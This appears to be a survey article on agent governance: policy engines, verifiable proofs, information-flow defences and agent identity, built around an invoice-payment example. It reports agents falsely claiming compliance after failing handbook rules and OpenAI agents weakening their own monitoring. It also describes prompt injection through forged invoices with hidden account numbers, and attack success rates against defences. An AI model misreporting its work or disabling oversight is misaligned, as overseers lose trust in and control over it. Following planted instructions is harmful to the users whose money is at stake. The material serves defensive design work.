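# Open-source governance tools and verifiable computing for AI agents

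## What has to be proved about an agent, and to whom

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, so that the model's outputs can move money, change records or deploy code in other systems. Governance software, much of it open source, controls which actions an agent may take. Verifiable computing, an older field, uses cryptography or special hardware to let a person check what a computer did without controlling that computer or repeating its work. The two are now used together because companies let agents take actions that affect outsiders, and those outsiders want better evidence than the company's word.

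### The agent loop and an invoice for 4,800 euros

At a developer event, Hannah Moran of the AI company Anthropic defined agents as "models using tools in a loop" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model itself only produces text. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a developer lists the available tools and the format of their inputs, and the model responds with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. Ordinary code then runs the operation and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model answers without requesting a tool. In OpenAI's coding agent, the program adds every call and result to the text that the model reads next, and a single turn can include hundreds of calls (Bolin, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, 2026).

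Ordinary code can inspect a tool call after the model requests it and refuse to run it. But agents are vulnerable because anything a tool returns, including a stranger's email, is added to the text that steers the model.

Many agents discover and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. When the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released a new version in July, it counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. Suppose a company runs an agent that handles supplier invoices, and an invoice for 4,800 euros arrives by email. The agent reads it, looks up the order in the company's accounts, and calls a payment tool that the company's bank offers over MCP. Under the July version the message would look like this, minus a few fields:

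```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: create_payment

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 17, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "create_payment",
   "arguments": {"payee": "DE89370400440532013000",
                 "amount": "4800.00", "currency": "EUR",
                 "reference": "INV-2207"},
   "_meta": {"io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
             {"name": "invoice-agent", "version": "1.0"}}}}
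```

The bank learns little from this except what somebody wants. The name `invoice-agent` is plain text that any program could have written. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a separate authorisation mechanism that can tie the request to a customer, but an ordinary access credential doesn't show which model chose the payee, which rules the company applied, or whether anything compared the invoice with the order. The MCP specification for tools recommends keeping a person in the loop who can deny a call, but companies automate invoices largely to avoid needing that person.

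### Why the checks sit outside the model

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei et al., 2025) makes the general case for putting safeguards around agents as well as inside them. It compares the many safety methods that change the model itself, through training or instructions, to driver training. Roads also have traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras, which affect every driver, however well trained. The paper uses "agent infrastructure" to mean the equivalent for agents, which consists of external technical systems and shared protocols that shape how they interact with the world. This infrastructure can attribute an action to an agent and to the person or firm behind it, govern interactions as they happen, and help detect or undo harm afterwards.

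Part of their argument concerns attackers. Nobody knows how to make a model fully resistant to manipulation, and in one of their examples, planted text leads an agent to drain its user's bank account. They propose an oversight layer that would catch such actions much as card companies catch fraud. The commercial part of their argument is that a bank will deal more readily with an agent if a legal person is responsible for it, as the registered owner is for a car.

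In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) simulated attacks on organisations whose agents send one another requests, using five different models as the agents. Without outside checks, an attacker with no credentials failed only 20% of the time, and only because the model happened to refuse. When the receiving side required a cryptographic identity, the attacker failed every time. Some models refused attacks that others carried out, so a company that changes its model may unintentionally change its security.

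Some infrastructure is useful only once others adopt it, as Chan and colleagues point out. The company can put an oversight layer around its invoice agent tomorrow, by itself, but an agent ID is of little use until the bank reads it. The Cooperative AI Foundation adds, in its call for research proposals *Strengthening Agent Infrastructure*, that the protocols now spreading tend to favour usefulness over security, and that network effects will make them hard to replace. It also notes that people can copy, modify or delete agents. This makes the comparison with a registered car weaker than it looks.

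### Who may lie or err

The company in the example is the operator, which runs the agent and controls the machine underneath (some papers say "host"). A model provider supplies the model's answers over the internet. Tool providers run the services that the agent calls, here the mailbox, the accounts database and the bank's payment tool. A relying party is anyone who must decide whether to trust the agent's action without controlling the agent. The bank is both a tool provider and, at the moment of payment, a relying party. An auditor is a relying party who asks months later about the whole year. The supplier is less directly involved, but writes the document that the agent reads.

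Researchers disagree about which of these parties to suspect, and a method that works well under one assumption can be worthless under another. The mildest assumption is that the model makes mistakes and everyone else is honest. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026), the operator's software issues a receipt for each tool call, using a key that the model never sees. If the model reports paying an invoice that it never paid, no receipt will match. The scheme doesn't protect the bank against a dishonest company, because the company holds the key.

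A document can also corrupt a model's behaviour without any observable change to the model, as Rhodes and Kang (2026) stress in *Proof of Execution*. For example, a forged PDF can contain a hidden line with a different account number, even if nobody at the company has lied. Rhodes and Kang therefore assume that the planning component may be compromised, and trust the gateway that permits actions and the recorder that logs them.

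Other authors suspect the firm itself. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who advertises a safeguard and skips it, as the company might if it promised the bank a fraud check on every payment and switched it off in a busy month. The user trusts the cloud provider's hardware instead of the developer. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) allows for an operator who does nearly anything, including swapping the model, altering its inputs, inventing outputs and showing only the flattering ones. It still assumes that the model provider and the tool providers behave honestly and do not collude with the operator. There is some precedent for suspecting the operator, as the paper cites a case of developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain.

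*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) assumes the adversary can control both the agent and the operator, so it takes evidence from the services that receive the agent's calls, at least one of which must be honest. For the invoice, the receiving service is the bank. This evidence helps the auditor a good deal but does little for the bank, which already knows what it received and wants to know what happened before that.

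### Stopping a payment and proving one

A policy engine is software outside the model that checks a proposed action against written rules before the agent carries it out. If the agent has picked up a forger's account number, refusing the payment saves 4,800 euros, while a log or signed receipt only shows afterwards where the money went. Refusals also need to be recorded, because an auditor wants to know how often the check was triggered and whether anybody bypassed it.

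Rhodes and Kang try to have both. In their design, only one component holds the credentials for changing anything, a gateway allows or denies each step, and the recorder has to seal an entry before the change takes effect. A validator later rejects any record in which a denial leads to an effect. But it cannot reject a payment that an employee made with a spare copy of the bank credentials, because that payment never entered the record. Rhodes and Kang count this as a failure of deployment and give it its own term, ε_tc, in the bound on how far anyone may rely on the system. That seems right, because the term depends on who in the company has the bank password, and longer keys do not shrink it.

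### Six claims

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, argue that evidence about identity, delegation, authorisation, execution and audit supports different claims, and that people who hold one kind too easily suppose they hold another. For the invoice, six claims need keeping apart:

1. **Who the agent acts for.** The bank wants to know that the company stands behind the request and gave this agent authority to pay suppliers.
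2. **Which policy was in force.** Say the company's rules require a second approval above 5,000 euros. An auditor who sees 4,800 will ask whether the limit really stood at 5,000 that day.
3. **Which code ran.** This means the program around the model, including the program that was supposed to do the checking.
4. **Which model answered.** The company may have declared one model and moved to a cheaper one. In the simulation by Nguyen and Husain, a quietly swapped model passed every identity check, because the agent's key and certificate had not changed. Only a comparison of the running model with the approved one stopped the attack.
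5. **What action was requested.** The exact payee, amount and reference matter here, since "a supplier payment" would cover the forger's account too.
6. **What its effect was.** The bank may have moved 4,800 euros once, twice or not at all.

One proof can cover several of these. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández write a request as

q = (id, α, res, c, pid, n, t)

where id is the agent, α the action, res the resource it touches (the company's account), c the context, pid the exact version of the policy, n a number that nobody may use twice, and t the time. Their proof binds these together, so that nobody can reuse an approval for this payment on another payee, or under last year's rules. The number n keeps the same approval from paying the invoice twice, provided that the party checking it remembers the numbers already spent.

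Yet the proof concerns the request as authorised, q_auth. It does not establish that q_exec, the request the software then executed, is the same one. The company's program could obtain approval for the supplier's account and then send the bank a different account number. The paper calls this gap structural because the proof is computed before the action and cannot constrain what comes later. Closing the gap takes evidence from the moment of execution, such as a receipt or a signed statement from trusted hardware.

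### What the six claims leave open

Even if all six claims are proved to the bank and the auditor, the supplier may never have delivered the goods. In that case, the right company, under the right policy and with approved code and the declared model, asked for a payment of 4,800 euros and got it, but the payment was a mistake. Each proof ties a record to an event, or a result to the computation that produced it. None of them shows whether the goods arrived, because that information was not an input to the computation.

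An agent's intentions are even harder to prove. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández state that a commitment to a request is not the agent's internal intent, and their construction proves nothing about the reasoning behind the request. A model that pays 99 invoices correctly to win a higher limit would produce the same proofs as one that pays them with no such aim.

Proof that a safeguard ran has the same limit. Jin and colleagues can prove that a particular safety filter processed an answer, but the filter caught 54% of the unsafe material in their test data, so an answer with a valid proof can still be unsafe. They ask that nobody advertise proof that the filter ran as proof that the answer is safe, and note that a malicious developer can study an open-source filter to get past it.

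The history of website privacy seals is evidence against assuming that firms willing to prove things are probably the better firms. Chan and colleagues cite the certifier TRUSTe, which often skipped checks it claimed to perform, and a 2009 study by Edelman, which found that sites with TRUSTe's seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. Cryptographic proof would prevent skipped checks, but it would not obviously prevent adverse selection, because the firms with the most to gain from a badge would still seek it.

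### Hashes, signatures and proofs

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of data, and in practice nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. If someone changes 4800.00 to 48000.00 in the payment request, its hash no longer matches the original. The hash also changes if someone writes 4800 instead of 4800.00, even though the payment is the same, so the parties have to agree on one exact format for requests before hashing them.

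A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. When the company signs the payment request, the bank can tell that the holder of the company's key approved exactly those bytes, but not who was holding the key. The receipts in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* use a keyed hash, which takes less computation but requires the same secret to make and check a receipt. The company would have to give the bank that secret to let it check a receipt, and the bank could then forge its own. Jin and colleagues changed a random byte of a signed statement in 100 trials and changed the agent's answer in another 100. Verification failed every time, as it should have, though the trials tested their code more than the mathematics.

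A proof system is sound if a false claim has practically no chance of passing, and complete if an honest proof of a true claim always passes. Soundness means that the company cannot persuade the bank that the declared model chose the payee when another model did. Completeness means that the bank's check never turns away a payment the declared model did choose. Grigor and colleagues write soundness as a bound on a cheating operator who produces an output m and a proof π:

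Pr[m is not authentic, and Verify(m, π) = 1] ≤ negl(λ)

Here λ is the security parameter, roughly the key length, and negl(λ) is a function that shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in λ.

Auditors use "complete" in a different sense, to mean that no action is missing from the record. An operator with a sound and complete proof system can still make 200 payments and show the auditor proofs for only 190. Grigor and colleagues concede that their operator can suppress outputs, choose which ones to reveal, or present an old proof again.

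This way of thinking about proof is decades older than language models. In 1991 Babai, Fortnow, Levin and Szegedy imagined one reliable PC monitoring a herd of supercomputers with unreliable software and untested hardware. *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, a 2015 survey by Walfish and Blumberg, took up the problem for cloud computing, where customers have to decide whether to believe the results they get from rented machines. Theorists had by then shown that a fully general solution exists, in which the machine supplies a proof along with its answer. Today there are also shortcuts, such as processors that sign a statement of what code they loaded, or several parties repeating the same computation. Grigor and colleagues object that all of these methods verify only a single run of a fixed program. The invoice agent's work passes through a mailbox, a model, an accounts database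 and a bank, perhaps under four different owners, and somebody has to combine proofs of the parts into a proof of the whole.

Each part depends on a trusted computing base, meaning everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) includes the processor, the storage and a small kernel that records actions in this base, and excludes the model, the tools and the network. The user trusts the kernel's record of the agent's behaviour without having to trust the behaviour itself. This assumes that the kernel's code is correct, which has not yet been shown by a machine-checked proof. If the invoice company keeps such a record on its own server, the bank's trusted computing base includes that server and, in effect, every employee with an administrator's password to it.

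## Checking each action against a policy before it runs

The easiest way to give the invoice agent a rule, such as never paying an account missing from the supplier register, is to write it into the model's instructions. Models usually follow such rules. But as Microsoft notes in its argument for a separate policy layer, the instructions share a stream of text with anything an attacker has managed to plant there. Training teaches models to give some of this text priority but doesn't guarantee that they will, and if the model calls the payment tool despite the rule, the payment goes through.

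### How often agents break rules in a prompt

Agents follow written rules less reliably over long tasks. *HANDBOOK.md and the Policy Compliance Gap* (Vaughan, 2026) discusses a benchmark that gives agents a handbook to follow. The pass rate was 36%. Agents lost track of the handbook's thresholds and named exceptions as tool results filled the model's context. When a run failed, the agent typically still reported that it had complied, so a company that relied on those reports to audit its agent would miss most violations.

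Still, a rule in the prompt is better than no rule. In Wizwand's *Policy Enforcement on PhantomPolicy*, a table of benchmark results from April 2026, agents broke policy in 95.3% of risky cases with no enforcement and in 40.7% with the policy in their prompt. Even the lower rate is far too high for an agent with access to a bank account.

Microsoft published its own test results that month. When the rules were only in the prompt, 12 of 45 adversarial requests (26.67%) led to a violation. Microsoft's policy layer stopped all 45. Fifteen of these requests were plain destructive commands, such as deleting a database table, fifteen tried to override the agent's instructions, and fifteen used a false pretext, such as a claimed order from the chief technology officer. The test also included 15 legitimate read-only requests, to catch a system that simply refuses everything, and the policy layer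 blocked none of them.

The 26.67% figure deserves less weight than it has received. The documentation in Microsoft's *Benchmark* describes the prompt-only baseline as code that "simulates an LLM with a safety prompt", and its average response time was 0.02 milliseconds. Microsoft's *Governance Overhead Benchmark* (2026) puts a real model call at an estimated 200 to 2,000 milliseconds. It therefore appears that the test used no live model and that the simulation's design in effect set the failure rate. The documentation also gives the baseline's catch rates as about 80% for direct commands and 30% for override attempts. Those rates alone would imply thirteen or fourteen failures, which is already more than twelve. The policy layer's perfect score also follows from its design, since it permitted only read queries and files in one directory, and the prohibited prompts asked for other things.

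The case for an outside check doesn't depend on exactly how often attacks succeed, because an attacker can try again. Gitpedia's *Agent governance toolkit*, a copy of the project's introduction, cites research in which attacks that adapted to the model's responses succeeded every time against GPT-4o and several contemporaries. Those models are old now and newer ones resist better, but someone who sends forged invoices to a thousand companies needs only a few of their agents to accept them.

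### One tool call, step by step

Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit is built around a policy engine, which the company's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* compares to an operating system kernel. Other packages handle matters such as agent identity. The simplest check is a list of permitted tools. *Governance at the Speed of Agents* (Siddique, 2026) shows a loan agent with three tools, one of which approves small loans, and a guard whose list contains only the other two. The guard blocks every call the model makes to the approval tool.

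MCP specifies how a tool call travels but provides no point at which software must check it. Developers therefore wrote their own checks, once for each agent framework. In June 2026 Microsoft released the Agent Control Specification (ACS), an open format that fixes when checks happen and what information they receive, so that one policy can serve agents built with different software. A separate project, the Agent Control Standard, has the same initials and launched six days earlier, as Futurum Group's *The Hard(er) Challenge in Agent Governance Is Authorization* points out. Microsoft's specification has eight interception points:

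| Interception point | When the check happens | What it could examine for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| `agent_startup` | Before a session begins | The agent's configuration and list of tools |
| `input` | When a request comes in | "Pay today's invoices" |
| `pre_model_call` | Before the model receives its context | The text of the PDF, including any hidden line |
| `post_model_call` | Before the program acts on the model's response | The model's proposed next step |
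| `pre_tool_call` | Before a tool runs | Payee, amount and reference |
| `post_tool_call` | Before a tool's result returns to the model | The email, or the bank's reply |
| `output` | Before the final answer goes out | The report to the accounts department |
| `agent_shutdown` | Before the session closes | The total paid, for the audit file |

For the payment itself, `pre_tool_call` matters most. When the model requests the payment, the program that runs the agent loop, which Microsoft calls the host, pauses and assembles a snapshot of everything the rule might need. ACS keeps no memory between calls. If a rule depends on earlier payments or on a manager's approval, the host program has to put these in the snapshot each time. ACS then arranges the material into a standard policy input, which for the 4,800-euro invoice might look like this:

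```
{
  "intervention_point": "pre_tool_call",
  "policy_target": {
    "kind": "tool_args",
    "path": "$.tool_call.args",
    "value": {"payee": "DE89370400440532013000",
              "amount": "4800.00", "currency": "EUR",
              "reference": "INV-2207"}
  },
  "snapshot": {
    "order": {"supplier_iban": "DE89370400440532013000",
              "currency": "EUR"}
  },
  "annotations": {"pdf_scan": {"hidden_text": false}},
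  "tool": {"name": "create_payment"}
}
```

The `order` block has to come directly from the company's accounts database. If the model filled it in after reading a forged PDF, the rule would compare the forger's account number with itself and find a match.

The `annotations` block holds evidence that ACS collects before it consults the policy. Microsoft's developer documentation, *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, allows this evidence to come from a classifier, a language model acting as judge, or any outside service that answers a query. Here, a scanner has checked the PDF for hidden text. The policy can use the result or ignore it. Microsoft describes ACS as deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same verdict, but those inputs include whatever the classifier or judge returned. If the scanner misses the hidden line, ACS will return the same wrong verdict every time. Microsoft's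 *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?* (2026) presents a managed policy engine on the company's Foundry cloud platform that also combines fixed rules with classifiers and judgments by language models. Buyers of either should ask which of their rules depend on a model.

The policy then returns a verdict, and Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* (ACS) defines how the host program must respond. If the verdict is `allow`, the program may proceed. If it is `warn`, the program may proceed but must record or display a warning. If it is `deny`, the program must block the action. If it is `escalate`, the program must send the action to an approver, or block it if no approval system is available. The version of ACS inside the toolkit adds a fifth verdict, `transform`, which supplies a changed version of the material, such as a report with bank details blacked out, for the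 host program to use instead of the original.

If an error occurs during the check, ACS returns `deny` with a reason code that begins with `runtime_error:`. Policies may not use this prefix, so staff can tell a crashed policy engine from a refused payment. Denying is the right default for a payment, although an error could now cause the company to miss a due date. The toolkit's existing engine also denies on errors, but it allows everything when no policy is loaded.

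ACS only returns the verdict, and the host program still has to enforce it. The toolkit usually runs the check in the same process as the agent loop, and Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* states that this is application-level software, without isolation by the operating system or hardware. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two agents had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring around them. An enforcement layer therefore has to run outside everything the agent has permission to change.

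At a minimum, then, the invoice agent should not hold the bank credentials or have write access to the rules or the program that applies them. A gateway can hold the credentials instead, as in the design by Rhodes and Kang. Since May 2026 the toolkit has also been available as a container that runs beside the agent, according to Microsoft's *Releases*. The checker has bugs of its own, and version 4.0.0 in June fixed several authorisation bypasses in it.

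### The payment rule in Rego and in Cedar

ACS leaves the rules themselves to existing policy languages, chiefly Rego and Cedar. Suppose the company wants every payment to match the account on file for the order, lets payments of up to 5,000 euros go through, and requires a second approval above that. In Rego, the language of the open-source Open Policy Agent, the rule could read:

```
package invoice_agent

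import rego.v1

default verdict := {"decision": "deny",
                    "reason": "does_not_match_order"}

args := input.policy_target.value
order := input.snapshot.order

matches_order if {
    args.payee == order.supplier_iban
    args.currency == order.currency
}

verdict := {"decision": "allow"} if {
    matches_order
    to_number(args.amount) <= 5000
}

verdict := {"decision": "escalate",
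            "reason": "second_approval"} if {
    matches_order
    to_number(args.amount) > 5000
}
```

For the genuine invoice, the payee and currency match the order and the amount of 4,800 euros is below the limit, so the verdict is `allow`. If the agent reads a forged copy and requests the same amount for the account GB29NWBK60161331926819, the payee no longer matches. Neither of the last two rules applies, so the default gives `deny` with the reason `does_not_match_order`. The check doesn't use the model's opinion as an input, so the verdict is the same even if the forgery completely convinced the model.

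Cedar, which Amazon Web Services developed, is a narrower language, made for authorisation alone. Each request names a principal (who is acting), an action, a resource and a context with further facts. The part of the rule that permits small payments would be:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"invoice-agent",
  action == Action::"create_payment",
  resource
) when {
  context.payee == context.order.supplier_iban &&
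  context.currency == context.order.currency &&
  context.amount_cents <= 500000
};
```

Cedar returns only allow or deny. It denies a request if no `permit` applies, and a single `forbid` that applies overrides any number of permits. In a large company, this lets the security team forbid payments to a particular country without first reading everyone else's rules. In Rego, the policy author decides how rules combine. Two rules that assign different verdicts to the same payment produce an error, which ACS would turn into a denial. Cedar also leaves out loops and recursion, which makes it practical for analysis tools to prove statements about a whole set of rules, such as that none of them lets the agent pay more than 5,000 euros by itself.

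A Rego rule can return any structured data, so the rule above can produce `escalate` directly, whereas Cedar needs help from the surrounding software to handle the approval step. Tigera, a network security company, gives an example in which a `forbid` rule blocks fund transfers unless the context records a person's approval. The gateway reads a label on the rule and holds a blocked request for review instead of discarding it. The approval is only one input to the decision, so a separate rule about the payee can still block a payment that a manager has approved.

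Missing data can make a policy unsafe in both languages. If the host program omits the `order` block, the comparison in Rego has no result and the default denies the payment. In Cedar, the same comparison raises an error, so Cedar skips the rule and denies the payment because no other rule permits it. Both versions fail safely because they list what the agent may do. If the policy's author had instead allowed all payments and then prohibited those with a mismatched payee, the missing block would have disabled the prohibition and the forger would have been paid. Cedar can check rules against a declared data format before deployment, which catches many mistakes of this kind.

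Neither version detects an agent splitting a 9,600-euro payment into two of 4,800. To detect that, a rule needs a running total that somebody has to keep. The toolkit's simpler YAML rules can use a count of calls in the session. An example in Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit* lets an agent send email only while the count is below five, and the integration keeps the count automatically. Siddique extends the idea to several agents at once. If three agents make 40, 35 and 30 calls within a minute, each number is moderate, but together they exceed a joint limit of 100, so the engine slows the agents down. Such limits work if the rule's author chose the right total in advance. For example, a limit on the number of payments would miss a few very large ones.

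### What the check costs in time

Microsoft says that evaluating a policy takes under 0.1 milliseconds and that a governed interaction between two agents takes 5 to 50 milliseconds. The smaller figure covers only comparing one proposed action with rules already in memory. The larger one would apply if the invoice agent asked a treasury agent on another machine to release the payment. Most of that time comes from cryptography and the network.

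| Step | Typical time | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Policy evaluation | under 0.1 ms | Every action |
| Trust score lookup | under 1 ms | Messages between agents |
| Signature check | 1–3 ms | Messages between agents |
| Network round trip | 1–10 ms | Agents on different machines |
| Introductory handshake | 10–50 ms | First message between two agents |

Microsoft made more detailed measurements on a Windows PC in April 2026. The policy check alone took a median of 0.009 milliseconds, rising to about 0.02 milliseconds with 100 rules. Adding a trust evaluation, a privilege check and a tamper-evident log entry brought the median to 0.069 milliseconds, about two thirds of it for the log. The slowest 1% of actions took at least 0.416 milliseconds. Microsoft says the full overhead for a single agent is 0.1 milliseconds, which is true of the typical action but not of the slowest ones, though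 the difference will rarely matter when paying invoices.

These measurements were all made inside one process, without network or disk access. The test timed the toolkit's engine for YAML and JSON rules, so it doesn't show how fast the Rego version of the payment rule would be. It also didn't include evidence from classifiers or language models. Having a model judge each payment adds another model call, which takes 200 to 2,000 milliseconds, and a human approver may not be available right away. Speed is a good reason for a company to use model judges sparingly, but not to skip the fixed rules.

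### Two permitted calls and one leak

The toolkit's main weakness is that it checks each call separately, as an example from Microsoft's own list of limitations shows. Suppose the policy lets an agent call `read_database` and `send_slack_message`. The agent can then read the customer list and post it to a public channel. Both calls pass because the input to the second check contains only a channel and some text, with nothing to show that the text came from the customer table.

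A rule that searches outgoing messages for patterns such as account numbers is a partial remedy, but it will miss a list that the model has reworded or summarised. A cap on the number of tool calls doesn't help, because the leak needs only two. The toolkit also inspects tool results before the model reads them. Microsoft wrote in April that this catches adversarial instructions "at the boundary", but according to its limitations page, the toolkit doesn't detect injected text that corrupts an agent's reasoning, and it is safer to plan on that basis.

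In May 2026 the toolkit gained a feature that checks an agent's actions against an approved plan. According to Siddique, the agent declares the actions it intends to take, a person or another system approves the list, and the toolkit compares each later action with it. In one example, an orchestrating agent declares that it will read a balance and transfer at most 1,000, and the approval expires after 300 seconds. The example uses the "soft block" setting, which lets an unplanned action go ahead but lowers the agent's trust score and sends an alert. For payments, a company would want the "hard block" setting, which denies the action.

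This narrows what a hijacked agent can do, but it doesn't solve the Slack problem. An agent that writes a weekly sales summary has to read the database and post to Slack, so both actions belong in its plan, and the approver sees nothing odd. And if the agent declares its plan after reading the forged PDF, the forger may already have influenced the plan.

ACS offers another approach, called information flow control. Each piece of data carries a label, such as "customer data", and each tool has a clearance. A policy can deny a call that would send labelled data to a tool without the clearance for it. That would stop the leak if the message were labelled as customer data. The host program, not ACS, has to track where data came from and supply the labels.

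That is hard when the data passes through a language model. The model reads the customer list along with everything else and writes new text, and nothing records which words of the output depend on which words of the input. The cautious solution is to treat everything the model writes after the query as customer data, but then an agent that has looked up one customer can't post anything to Slack for the rest of the session, not even a meeting reminder.

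### Tracking data and narrowing privileges

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, gets around this by keeping untrusted data away from the model that plans. According to the account in *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later system that builds on it, CaMeL extends a two-model pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. A planning model turns the user's request into a short program. A second, quarantined model reads untrusted documents and extracts values from them, but cannot call tools or give the planning model instructions. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls. For the invoice, the planning model might write:

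```
mail  = get_latest_invoice()
inv   = extract(mail.pdf, ["reference", "amount"])
order = find_order(inv.reference)
create_payment(payee=order.supplier_iban,
               amount=inv.amount,
               currency=order.currency,
               reference=inv.reference)
```

A hidden line in the PDF that names another account now reaches only the quarantined model. It cannot add a payment, nor can it supply the payee, because the program takes the payee from the accounts database. It can still corrupt the values the model extracts, so the forger could inflate the amount or give the reference of a different order so that the company pays a different supplier.

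CaMeL's second layer is meant for such cases. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function receives the call, its arguments and their tags, and returns allow or deny. The company could refuse any payment whose amount comes solely from an email. In the Slack example, the customer list's tag would limit its readers to, say, the sales team. A message computed from the list inherits the tag, so the policy denies posting it to a public channel, which other people can read. A message about Friday's meeting has no such restriction and goes through, even in the same session.

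FIDES, which a group at Microsoft published in 2025, follows the same principle but gives the planning model more freedom. It gives data two labels, one for confidentiality and one for trustworthiness. The system keeps tool results in variables whose contents the planning model doesn't see by default. The model can open a variable if needed, but the whole conversation then carries that variable's labels. An agent can thus read an untrusted document and change its plan, but it can no longer use tools that require trusted input.

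Progent, also from 2025, restricts privileges by task without tracking where data goes. Its rules specify which tools an agent may call and with which arguments, and a language model can draft them from the user's request. For "pay invoice 2207", the agent might get read access to the mailbox and permission for one payment to one supplier. Progent is easier to add to an existing agent because developers don't have to redesign the agent's loop. But the Slack leak remains possible whenever a task needs both tools, and if a model drafts the rules, any error in how it interprets the task carries over into the policy.

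CaMeL's protection requires the planning model to write code for data it has not seen, whereas an ordinary agent can look at each tool's output and adapt. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents that exchange messages, found that both the original and the extended system needed a full description of each tool's return format to perform reasonably. The existing tool descriptions in its two test environments did not include this. The paper treats adding it as a modest job that developers do once for a given set of tools. That seems fair for a company with ten internal tools, but less clearly so for an agent that discovers services over MCP as it works, because declaring an output format is optional in MCP. Some requests, such as "do whatever the supplier asks in this email", cannot be turned into a program in advance at all.

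CaMeL checks its policies at each tool call, so a plan that breaks a rule at its fifth step may already have carried out the first four. *CaMeLoT* extends CaMeL with temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time, with the aim of verifying a plan before it runs. Rules in this language can also require that something eventually happens, for example that every approved invoice gets paid. A check that only allows or denies single calls cannot express such a requirement.

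### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated email, cloud storage, Slack, banking and travel booking. The agent works on a user's task while some of the tool results contain planted instructions. The benchmark measures how often the attack succeeds and how many tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. Both measurements are needed because an agent that does nothing would resist every attack but complete no tasks.

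Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. But its protection depends on the kind of attack. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), attacks that falsify data instead of giving instructions succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defence and 23.1% of the time against CaMeL with its policies switched on.

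AgentDojo's standard attack has become a weaker test of defences, because its wording is fixed and newer models have become good at ignoring it. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks for AgentDojo's tasks, the standard attack succeeded less than 10% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a 2026 model, without any defence. A low success rate on such a model is therefore much weaker evidence that a defence works than a drop from 50% on an older model. PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions, reduced the standard attack's success rate to zero on the same model, but *AutoDojo*'s generated attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time overall and 13.2% of the time in the banking tasks. Ordinary task completion also fell from 89.5% to 54.4%, which is a large loss for little benefit on a model that already resisted most of the standard attacks.

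The risk also depends on how much the user's request leaves the agent to decide. *AutoDojo* grouped tasks by this measure. On the banking tasks, with the older Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the action itself open, 23.2% in the middle group, and 13.9% when the user specified everything. The groups are small, but the same order appeared for most of the prompt-based and filter-based defences. "Deal with the invoices in my inbox" is an open request, and it is the instruction that a company buying an invoice agent most wants to give.

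## Agent identity and delegated authority

The company's policy engine can stop its invoice agent from paying a forger, but the bank can't see the policy engine. It sees a request for 4,800 euros from a sender using the name `invoice-agent`, and must decide who is asking and whether that party may spend the company's money. The problem is growing quickly. According to Microsoft (2026), organisations have registered more than 50 million agents in its Agent 365 management service since May, which raises the question of who owns each one.

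### What the identity refers to

An agent consists of a program, a model, a prompt and some tools. A company can quickly change any of these or run many copies at once. Whether a changed version or a copy is still the same agent depends on what the identity refers to.

| Identity refers to | After someone copies the agent | After a code update | After a change of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signing key | Every copy with the key signs as the same agent | Same identity | Same identity |
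| A workload (a program running in a known place) | A copy on an unknown machine gets no identity | Depends on what the operator registered | Same identity |
| A legal person | The same person answers for every copy | Same identity | Same identity |
| A configuration | Exact copies match | New identity | New identity, if the configuration includes the prompt |

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, object to relying on keys alone because a thief who copies the key can run different code and still produce valid signatures. They also argue that responsibility must ultimately rest with a person or organisation, because AI systems have no legal standing and the law attributes an agent's acts to whoever it acts for.

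Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit follows the same principle and requires a human sponsor for every agent. The requirement is weak in practice. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026) defines the sponsor as an email address that must contain an @ sign, and it recommends but does not require verifying the address.

### The open building blocks

**SPIFFE** (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) gives names to workloads. When a program starts, software on the same machine checks facts about it, such as its service account, against a register. If they match, the program receives a short-lived certificate with a name such as `spiffe://buyer.example/invoice-agent`, so it doesn't need a stored password. In Microsoft's toolkit, these certificates last an hour by default. SPIFFE works well inside one company, but the bank would have to accept the company's certificate issuer,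 and the name doesn't show who authorised a payment.

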